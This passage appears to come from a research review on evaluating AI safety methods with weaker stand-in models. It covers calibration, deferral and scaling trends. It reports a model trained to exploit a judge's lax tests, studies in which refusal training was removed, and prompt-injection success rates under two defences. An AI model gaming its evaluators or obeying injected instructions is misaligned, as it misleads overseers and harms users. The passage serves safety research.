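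Ranking methods isn't sufficient for deciding whether one is good enough to use. If a developer required 85% accuracy, debate would fail with the model judge and pass with human judges. Ranking is also insufficient when another model will be trained on the judge's labels, because that model may copy the judge's particular mistakes, as in the weak-to-strong experiments.

Training a model to win the judge's approval is riskier still, since the model can learn to exploit whatever the judge overlooks. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the stand-in rewarded programs that passed two easy tests, and people also came to prefer the trained model's programs. Checking whether the stand-in and the people agreed about which model was better would have found nothing wrong, even though the programs had hardly improved on the full set of tests.

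## Whether a weakened model is unsure in the right places

Suppose two agents each answer 60% of a set of questions correctly. One gives every answer with 60% confidence and the other gives every answer with 95%. If an agent is right with frequency *a* and always states confidence *c*, its average Brier score is

*a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*² = *a*(1 − *a*) + (*c* − *a*)²

The first agent scores 0.24. The second scores 0.24 + 0.35², or about 0.36, and the whole difference comes from its overconfidence.

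Suppose each agent must ask an expert for help whenever its confidence is below 70%. The first agent always asks and the second never does. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the first agent gets 90% of the questions right with the expert's help, and the second gets 60%. Researchers who had checked only the agents' own accuracy would think the two were interchangeable.

Good calibration isn't enough either. A third agent might state 90% confidence on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, and be right exactly that often. It is as well calibrated and as accurate as the first agent, but it asks for help half as often.

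| Agent | Accuracy alone | Stated confidence | Brier score | Questions passed to the expert | Accuracy with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | Always 60% | 0.24 | All | 90% |
| Second | 60% | Always 95% | 0.36 | None | 60% |
| Third | 60% | 90% or 30% | 0.15 | Half | 90% |

The third agent's confidence tends to be higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones. The AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The third agent has an AUROC of 0.81. The first two have 0.5, which means that their confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

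A stand-in should be unsure about the same questions as its target, which a good AUROC does not guarantee. Two agents could both fit the third row of the table and still ask for help with opposite halves of the test.

### Four ways for a model to show doubt

Researchers can look for doubt in several places:

- the confidence that the model states in words or numbers
- the probability that the model assigns to its answer, which they can read only if they have access to the model's internal scores
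- a refusal to answer, or an "I don't know"
- a request for help or for clarification.

Refusals and stated confidence don't always agree as signs of doubt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Most of the refusals came on questions about the exact wording of famous books, and most of those refusals were about copyright, so a researcher who counted refusals as doubt would often have been measuring copyright policy. Anthropic's models hardly ever refused and stated lower confidence instead.

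The clearest case of disagreement within a model comes from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), which tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions. Of these, 575 had more than one reasonable reading. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly said so for 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the question, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and none asked a clarifying question in more than about 5% of cases.

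The models recognised ambiguity less well than the first figure suggests, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. Still, the gap between 60% and 5% is too large to be explained by a bias towards calling questions ambiguous, so the same model can look doubtful or confident depending on the task.

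Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer, although a passage about the 1982 film can't show which film the user meant. Su and Cardie also compared the models' reasons for finding a question ambiguous with people's. People often cited an unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a battlefield. The models cited scope much less often and cited a shared name too often. So even if a model and a person are unsure about the same question, they may ask the user different things.

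### Earlier findings on size and fine-tuning

In 2022, the evidence suggested that larger models were better judges of their own answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' answer probabilities matched their accuracy well. This calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt, but got much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

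Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question before trying it. One test used two models of roughly equal ability but different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The effect was modest, but it is direct evidence that equally able models can be unsure about different questions.

There is a good reason for a pretrained model to be calibrated. Suppose it chooses between two options and gives 95% to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

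−0.6 ln 0.95 − 0.4 ln 0.05 ≈ 1.23

Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Its average loss is about 0.67 if it gives each of its answers a probability of 60%, and higher if it gives them more. Pretraining reduces loss, so it tends to remove this kind of overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument general. If multiplying every probability above some threshold by the same factor would lower the loss, training still has an easy improvement to make. The argument covers only a weak form of calibration, at a single threshold.

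Later training has other goals and can undo the calibration a model gains in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning. *LitCab* (2023) reports that Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from the LLaMA model, had much worse calibration than LLaMA. The damage may be fairly shallow, since Kadavath and colleagues repaired much of it on several tests by adjusting the temperature, a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme.

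*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from three families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and sorted the responses into right, wrong and avoided. As developers made the models larger and fine-tuned them to follow instructions, the share of right answers rose, but avoidance fell sharply and wrong answers replaced much of it. Avoidance also didn't reliably increase with difficulty, so it wasn't concentrated on the questions the models were likely to get wrong.

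Much of the older, weaker models' avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so it doesn't show that they were more humble. A researcher who used one of these models as a stand-in for a cautious person would be mistaking incoherent output for caution.

The drop in refusals wasn't permanent. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the training reward for saying "I don't know" changed how the models traded correct answers against false ones. How often a model declines therefore depends on its developer's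 choices as well as its knowledge, and researchers can't infer it from the model's score.

### Newer models

The best recent comparison of small and large models is *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026). Three models read descriptions of computing tasks, such as repairing a configuration, and estimated the probability of success on each before attempting it. Each model then tried every task 32 times. The predictions in the table are approximate because each is the sum of the success rate and the reported overestimate.

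| Model | Success, easier tasks | Prediction | Success, harder tasks | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| GLM-5.2, a much larger model | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |

On the easier tasks, the three models' predictions differ by at most 9 points, while their success rates differ by up to 31 points. All three models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but not by enough. On one task, both Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

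Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found the same pattern in 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On both a science test and a test built around common misconceptions, every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which barely changed with size.

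The most common way to weaken a model is to replace it with a smaller one, which lowers accuracy but leaves stated confidence much the same. If the small model is standing in for a person who knows that the task is beyond them, it will output far too few requests for help.

Shen's models were also poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Those with fewer than 2 billion parameters had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level, and the largest reached only 0.63 to 0.66. Higher accuracy didn't guarantee a higher AUROC. Gemma3-12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.51.

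Among stronger models, calibration differs widely between developers. *ConfidenceBench* reports Brier scores, where lower is better, from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.367 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Within each generation, the larger model always did better. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was much closer to calibrated.

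Even a frontier model becomes badly overconfident when problems are hard enough. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked one to estimate its chances of solving 87 open problems in mathematics and then try to solve them. It gave itself a 62% chance on average and solved about 10%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, while stating 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. But its AUROC was 0.71, so its estimates were still useful for deciding which problems to try first.

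Most of these results concern short answers or a single prediction, and size may help less when a model writes at length. *LitCab* found that larger models were better calibrated on short answers but not always on long ones. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared pretrained models' uncertainty at each step of writing with how well they predicted real text. For ordinary prose, models of different sizes were about equally miscalibrated. At the paper's estimated rate, reducing the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data.

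### Knowing nothing and knowing a little

A weaker model isn't necessarily worse at recognising its limits. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say that it doesn't know, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how far to trust what it knows. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, who show that, for facts with no pattern to them, such as birthdays, a calibrated pretrained model should produce false answers at least about as often as the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data.

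If this is right, two ways of limiting training data should produce different kinds of doubt. If the text is randomly cut to a tenth, many facts that appeared ten times will appear about once, so the model will partly know a great deal. If a whole subject is removed, the model will have no partial knowledge of it. The second model could be more honest about that subject, though this doesn't necessarily follow from the argument.

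The measurements show that a model can easily fail to use this advantage. On Shen's science test, Gemma3-1B got 25.5% right, about what guessing would give, and was still highly confident. Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success on a task it never completed, but on another task it predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, so its uncertainty wasn't entirely random.

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model might guess even when it knows nothing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Guessing a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while admitting ignorance has none. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore encourage guessing. A model that is truly ignorant of a subject may still be strongly inclined to answer questions about it.

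### How each way of weakening affects doubt

The available results are mixed on whether shorter training makes models less well calibrated. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial grammars, and the models' calibration error fell as training went on. In the image classifiers of *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), longer pretraining improved accuracy but made calibration slightly worse, while the amount of pretraining data had little consistent effect. Neither kind of model is much like a language model judging a debate.

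Researchers have suitable models for a better test. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) used eight sizes of Pythia and checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter version. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) used checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Marin, two newer open families. Both studies follow a model through its own training, but to choose between an early checkpoint and a small finished model, researchers would need to compare the two at equal accuracy.

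The main studies of filtered models tested what the models knew but not how sure they were, so the Māori argument remains a prediction for those models. We also can't tell how much of the overconfidence in Shen's models came from compression, because all of them ran in compressed form and there were no uncompressed copies for comparison.

Password-locked models have the same gap, because Greenblatt and colleagues scored their answers as right or wrong, which leaves their confidence unknown. That confidence probably depends heavily on how researchers collect the weak model's answers for training. If the weak model gives one option 60% and the other 40%, and researchers draw its answers at random from those probabilities, the locked model should learn to give about 60% and 40% as well. If they always take the weak model's favourite, the locked model can learn to be nearly certain of that option.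 The two locked models would have the same favourite answers and the same accuracy, like the first two agents in the example above.

We have even less reason to expect good calibration after unlearning. Kalai and colleagues' argument depends on training that reduces loss, but gradient ascent increases the loss on the material to forget. This pushes the model away from the right answer without training it to spread its confidence evenly over the alternatives. It could end up with high confidence in a wrong answer, where a model that never learned the material would have low confidence in every answer. The unlearning experiments described earlier mostly measured accuracy, so they don't show whether this happens.

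Withholding a text seems to have a more natural effect. Kadavath and colleagues' models had learned to predict whether they could answer questions on their own, without supporting text. When the researchers added a relevant document to the prompt, the models predicted a higher chance of success, as they should have. A judge that can't see an article may therefore become less sure for the right reason, at least after similar training. But Su and Cardie's models became less likely to ask for clarification whenever they had a passage to read, even when the passage didn't resolve the ambiguity.

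Prompt instructions have the worst record of making a model unsure in the right places. In the forecasting experiments, models told to ignore recent events were still confident where a forecaster who didn't know about those events would hesitate. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) examined hesitation more directly in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, using 630 remarks from ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They instructed GPT-4.1 to play a novice and continue from what a student had just said.

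The simulated student's remarks were longer than the real students' and followed much more closely from what came before. The real students were often brief, uncertain or stuck. After one of them said "Let's get the second hint", the simulated student explained the entire solution. An experiment that used it to study when people ask for help would miss that behaviour. Giving the model more information about the problem made its remarks even more coherent.

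Borchers and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that the real student would get the next step right. Students got about 36% of the steps right. The model predicted 69% on average when it was given only the student's last remark, and 83% when it was also given the problem and the earlier attempts. Its AUROC was 0.53 in the first case and 0.57 in the second, barely better than chance. These are predictions about other people, so they don't show how confident a simulated novice would be in its own answers. But they suggest that the model is poor at identifying where novices struggle, which it would need to do well to imitate their doubts.

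When asked for a yes or no instead of a probability, GPT-4.1 predicted success on 42% and 56% of the steps, which was much closer to the truth. But its predictions still correlated very weakly with what students actually did. The prompts were deliberately simple, so a more detailed one might do better, and all the data came from ten students in one subject.

Lowering a model's reasoning effort is another way to weaken it without training. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. Some of the higher score at low effort may reflect lower accuracy rather than worse judgement about when the model was right.

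### When the result depends on the weak agent's doubts

The two OpenAI models show how much the result of a deferral experiment can depend on how often the model declines to answer. If an expert who is right 90% of the time answers every question the model declines, the final score is 22% + 0.52 × 90%, or about 69%, with GPT-5-thinking-mini and about 25% with o4-mini. The models' own scores differ by 2 points, in o4-mini's favour, but a researcher would call the scheme a success after testing it with GPT-5-thinking-mini and useless after testing it with o4-mini.

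Weak-to-strong experiments can also depend on the supervisor's uncertainty, because its labels are usually probabilities. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were "typically well-calibrated", whereas Shen's small models were overconfident, but the two studies measured different things. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their supervisors on correct answers, which penalised false confidence directly, and used the probabilities the supervisors assigned to each label. Shen asked chat models to write down their confidence as a number.

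Burns and colleagues also tried training the student only on the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, the top 5% to 20% in each category. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping when they were about 70% to 80% accurate. This method, like Anthropic's later method of correcting labels, can work only if the supervisor tends to be more confident in its correct labels than in its wrong ones.

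A well-calibrated stand-in is a problem if the people it represents are badly calibrated, and they may well be. Zhou and colleagues asked participants to judge whether models' answers were right, and let them say they were unsure. The participants could tell which questions were hard, but they still often accepted wrong answers to them. A small supervisor model with well-calibrated labels might therefore be better than a person at marking its own doubtful judgements. If so, methods that use the supervisor's confidence will look more promising with the small model than they would with people.

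One remedy is to adjust the stand-in's confidence after the fact. Shen used a standard method called Platt scaling, which turns a stated confidence *c* into

*c*′ = σ(*a* · log(*c* / (1 − *c*)) + *b*)

where σ converts any number into a probability and *a* and *b* come from fitting 200 questions with known answers. This worked very well on average confidence. For Gemma3-1B on the science test, the typical difference between confidence and accuracy (the expected calibration error) fell from 0.69 to 0.03. Adjusting the temperature alone reduced it only to 0.26, because that method can't bring a confidence above 50% down below 50%, and the model was right only a quarter of the time.

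But Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. If the model was more confident about question 7 than question 12 before the adjustment, it still is afterwards. Researchers can therefore give a stand-in its target's rate of help requests, and even its target's level of overconfidence, but they can't change which questions trigger those requests first.

Shen then tested whether the adjusted confidence could support a rule for when the model should defer to a person. The rule had to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the model would be wrong on at most 20% of the questions it answered itself. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test met this standard, and none did when the limit was lowered to 10%. The standard is strict given only 200 questions to learn from, and Gemma3-12B failed it on the science test despite being right 89% of the time. Still, most of these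 models would be risky choices for an experiment that assumes a weak agent defers when it is likely to be wrong.

Experimenters can also make the cost of a wrong answer explicit. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. An agent with confidence *c* can then expect

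*c* − (1 − *c*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. Giving the same rule to people and to the stand-in would remove one source of disagreement, since both would have the same reason to decline. It wouldn't help much with a model that is 95% sure of everything.

Researchers have to compare a stand-in with its target question by question to find out whether it is unsure in the right places, because similar average scores can hide large differences. In *ConfidenceBench*, one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models' scores. But the volunteer was right on 70.5% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 82.7%, so the volunteer must have been better at knowing which answers to doubt.

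The formula for error consistency also works for decisions to defer. If a person and a model each defer on 30% of the questions, they will make the same decision on 58% of them by chance. If they make the same decision on 70%, their agreement beyond chance is about 0.29. Researchers can calculate this without knowing the correct answers, so it is one of the few checks on a stand-in that would still work on tasks nobody can mark.

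## From weaker models today to stronger ones later

Conclusions about future AI systems rest on trend agreement, the assumption that a pattern measured on weaker models will continue in stronger ones. This assumption has held well for some quantities and poorly for others.

### What an extrapolation needs

To extrapolate, researchers need to measure the same quantity in models of several strengths, fit a curve to the results, and have some reason to expect the curve to continue. Finding that reason is the hardest part, because different curves can fit the same results but lead to different predictions for stronger models.

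Suppose a model fails a safety test 40% of the time. A second model, trained with ten times as much computation, fails 30% of the time, and a third, with ten times more again, fails 20%. If *x* is the number of tenfold increases, a straight line fits perfectly:

failures (%) = 40 − 10*x*

At *x* = 4, two steps beyond the strongest model, the line gives zero. But a U-shaped curve fits just as well:

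failures (%) = 40 − 10*x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)

The last term is zero for all three models, so we can't tell from their results whether it belongs. If it does, the failure rate soon stops falling and then rises to 24%. A third curve, which cuts the odds of failure by the same factor at every step, misses the first result by only 2 points and predicts 8%.

| Tenfold increases in computation | Measured | Straight line | U-shaped curve | Constant cut in the odds |
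|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | – | 10% | 16% | 13% |
| 4 | – | 0% | 24% | 8% |

The straight line can't hold indefinitely, since one step later it predicts a failure rate of −10%. If the researchers ran 100 tests on each model, the standard error of the line's prediction at *x* = 4 is also about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 18% even if the relationship is linear. More tests would reduce this error but wouldn't show which curve to use.

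Researchers can test the curve by fitting it without the strongest model and seeing how well it predicts that model's result. This catches curves that already predict poorly, but it can't reveal a turning point that occurs only in models stronger than any tested.

Measurement errors distort a trend less if they are the same for models of every strength. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete about half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated these horizons in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because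 multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged. An untested concern was that the people timed on harder tasks may have been more skilled. That error would grow with task difficulty, so it could change the growth rate too.

The same reasoning applies to stand-ins. If a model judge always misses half as many lies as a person would, it understates how many lies people miss but still shows the right trend. If that ratio changes as the liars get stronger, the trend is wrong too.

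### Why loss is easier to predict than an ability

Loss has been the great success of extrapolation in AI. If developers keep the training method the same and only make the model larger, loss roughly follows a power law:

*L* ≈ *E* + *A* · *N*<sup>−α</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters, *A* and α come from fitting the formula to smaller models, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because no model can predict text perfectly. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in size removes about 11% of the loss above *E*. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in the post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

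Loss is so predictable for three reasons. Pretraining reduces it directly. It also changes gradually, since a model can give the right token a higher probability long before that token becomes its first choice. And it averages over very many predictions, which hides sudden changes in a few of them. If a model abruptly learns a skill that cuts its loss from 3 to 0.1 on one token in a million, its average loss falls by 0.0000029, too little to see on a graph.

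The last reason is also why a good forecast of loss is little help in predicting particular abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of its base models, which have had only pretraining. Yang Liang (2026), in a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, lists the abilities OpenAI saw at different values. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason effectively step by step. Below 0.8, models made great advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics, and at about 0.76 they solved one long-open mathematical problem after another.

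OpenAI attached those abilities to the curve afterwards. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reprints a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which values. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects further new abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, but according to Yang he thinks people don't yet have tests to measure them. So a safety researcher who knew a future model's exact loss would still have to guess what it could do.

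Not knowing *E*, the loss that can't be removed, adds to the difficulty. A model with a loss of 0.7 still has room to improve if *E* is 0.6, but it is almost perfect if *E* is 0.69. Near that limit, a tiny drop in loss could accompany a very large gain in ability.

### Sudden gains

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues described many tasks on which smaller models scored at about chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called these abilities emergent because they could not be predicted from the smaller models' results. This was worrying for safety research because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

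A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task needs ten steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and it earns a point only if all ten are right. Then

*P*(point) = *p*<sup>10</sup>

As the success rate on a single step, *p*, rises from 50% to 70%, the overall score rises from 0.1% to 3%, which looks like almost no progress. When *p* rises another 20 points, to 90%, the score jumps to 35%. Researchers who scored single steps would have expected that jump because they would have seen the underlying skill improving earlier.

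The scoring doesn't explain every jump. Du and colleagues still found their loss threshold on some exams and mathematics problems when they used scores that change gradually. The two papers can both be right about different tasks.

The reply is also less reassuring than it seems, because an all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. A ten-step cyberattack, for example, fails if any step fails. With Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, researchers can better forecast when such an attack will become likely by measuring each step separately, but the risk itself could still rise very quickly.

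### Tasks where larger models did worse

Trends sometimes change direction as models grow. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, collected 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. One kind of task is an instruction to end a famous saying with an unexpected word. A small model may follow the instruction because it doesn't know the saying well, but a larger model knows the saying and may give the usual ending.

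*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested models trained with up to five times as much computation as those in the contest. As models got larger, performance fell and then recovered on six of the 11 tasks, and kept falling on four. Extrapolating from the contest results would have missed the recovery. Models probably first become good enough to be misled by a distraction, such as the familiar ending, and later become good enough to ignore it.

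Researchers discovered the recovery by testing a stronger model. Fitting a curve to the earlier results would not have predicted it, and nothing in those results distinguished the six tasks where performance recovered from the four where it didn't. Safety could follow the opposite pattern, with a failure fading over several model sizes and then returning once models are capable of a more sophisticated version of it.

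### Picking winners with small training runs

Developers often only need to know which of two options will work better in a large model, which is much easier to predict than how well either will work. They train small models with each option and choose the one that does better.

*DataDecide* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, tested this with 25 sets of training data. The researchers trained models of several sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, on each set and checked whether the small models ranked the sets in the same order as the largest. Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairwise comparisons right. Fitting curves through several sizes was no more accurate for the same amount of computation. The small models' rankings were more useful when the researchers measured the probability the models gave to right answers instead of counting right answers, as the argument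 about sudden gains would suggest.

Random guessing would get half of the comparisons right, so 80% is a good result. But 25 datasets make 300 pairs, and about 60 of them would still come out in the wrong order. The step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is also far shorter than the one researchers rely on when they use today's models to choose a safety method for much stronger ones.

The ranking of some training methods changes as models grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements to training help little or even do harm in small runs but become valuable in large ones. He illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations and 4 times as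 efficient in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. If another method made both runs 1.5 times as efficient, it would do better in small tests, and a developer who chose it for that reason would miss more than half of the possible gain in the large run.

Small training runs sometimes find methods that are later used in much larger ones. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* (2026) examines a public race to train a language model with 124 million parameters as fast as possible. One of the race's early records used Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights, which the developers of the far larger Kimi K2 later adopted. We can't tell from such cases how often methods that win at small scale also succeed at large scale, because the race's records contain only the ideas that worked.

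Researchers can at least repeat small runs to reduce noise. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this with different random seeds, training models on combinations of methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models by test scores and found that, in runs of up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and better methods by a factor of 3.7. If Davidson is right, the figure for methods may be too low for large models. These studies all ranked options by ability, so they don't show how often researchers would pick the safer option from a small run.

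### Harmful ability behind the safeguards

The few safety failures that researchers have measured at many sizes don't follow a common pattern. The clearest rise comes from Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They studied what happens when someone removes the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, using Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. For each model they calculated

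effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions about relevant science that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance rises when the safeguards are removed.

With safeguards in place, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and their scores stayed below 0.05. After brief fine-tuning or a direct edit to the weights, compliance rose to as much as 95%. The gap between scores with and without safeguards grew with model size in both families. On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest. At 95% compliance, these two models would score 0.52 and 0.81. Greater knowledge would therefore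 widen the gap considerably even if removing the safeguards worked equally well at every size.

The trend is more informative than the scores, because a model that knew nothing would score 0.25 by guessing on every four-option question and complying with every request. Dombrowski and colleagues also caution that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones, that they tested only two model families, and that these models' safeguards weren't designed to resist tampering. The largest Llama model was too big for their standard method, so they fine-tuned a compressed copy and couldn't try the direct edit on it.

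Testing only the intact models would have shown a nearly flat trend despite the growing danger, because the larger models knew more but still refused. A flat trend is therefore weak evidence that nothing is changing if the measure combines two quantities that can offset each other.

### Hidden instructions in e-mails and web pages

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text an AI agent will read, such as an e-mail. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran 929 such attacks on each of 15 open models, most with fewer than 12 billion parameters. Without a defence, the agents carried out the attacker's goal in 16.7% of cases. Within the two families tested at several sizes, Qwen3 and Gemma-4, the attacks succeeded more often against larger models. One reason may be that an agent needs some skill to carry out the attacker's goal.

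Under a defence called Progent, the agent's own model writes rules about which actions to allow. The share of successful attacks under Progent rose with model size, from 3.0% to 14.2% across the Qwen3 models and from 0% to 12.7% across the Gemma-4 models, even though larger models might seem likely to write better rules. Researchers who tested only the smallest Gemma-4 model would have seen no successful attacks and could have overestimated how well Progent protects larger models.

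Other failures in the same study followed different patterns. CaMeL, another defence, has the model write a program for each task. The share of tasks for which the model wrote no runnable program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the Gemma-4 models got larger. Across all 15 models, Xu and colleagues found no significant relationship between general capability and how often the models' rules or programs failed. But with so few models, a correlation has to be above about 0.5 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate trend. The model families also differ in many ways besides size.

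### Do stronger models fail more consistently?

If a future system fails, it matters whether it makes the same mistake every time or behaves erratically. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal calls for different precautions from one that occasionally does something senseless. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt each task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

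error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Incoherence is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 if all the error comes from scatter.

Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models were all more incoherent on tasks where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so to account for difficulty, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or programming task. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, though about as successful as the shorter ones.

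The effect of model size depended on difficulty. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they became more coherent on easy exam questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. The reason is that the two parts of the error shrink at different speeds. If bias² falls as *N*<sup>−*a*</sup> and variance as *N*<sup>−*b*</sup>, then

incoherence = *V* · *N*<sup>−*b*</sup> / (*B* · *N*<sup>−*a*</sup> + *V* · *N*<sup>−*b*</sup>)

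where *B* and *V* are constants. This approaches 1 whenever *a* is greater than *b*. For example, a small model might have a bias² of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one might have 2 of each. Incoherence rises from 40% to 50%, but the larger model has less error of both kinds. The result doesn't mean that stronger models behave more erratically overall.

Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small models to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models learned the goal faster than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that future failures on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

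That is a large step from exam questions. Researchers need a known right answer to measure bias, and the paper's tasks gave the models little reason to pursue any other goal. Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to dominate if developers train a very capable model towards a badly chosen goal. The evidence is fairly strong for longer tasks but mixed for larger models.

| What the researchers measured | Models | Trend with size |
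|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability without safeguards | Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 | Steady rise |
| Dangerous capability with safeguards | Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 | Roughly flat, though one Llama model complied more often |
| Obeying hidden instructions | Qwen3, Gemma-4 | Steady rise |
| Programs for CaMeL that won't run | Gemma-4 | Fall |
| Failures of rules and programs that models wrote | 15 models from several families | None that was significant |
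| Incoherence on easy exam questions | Qwen3 | Fall |
| Incoherence on the hardest exam questions | Qwen3 | Level or rising, with a lot of noise |

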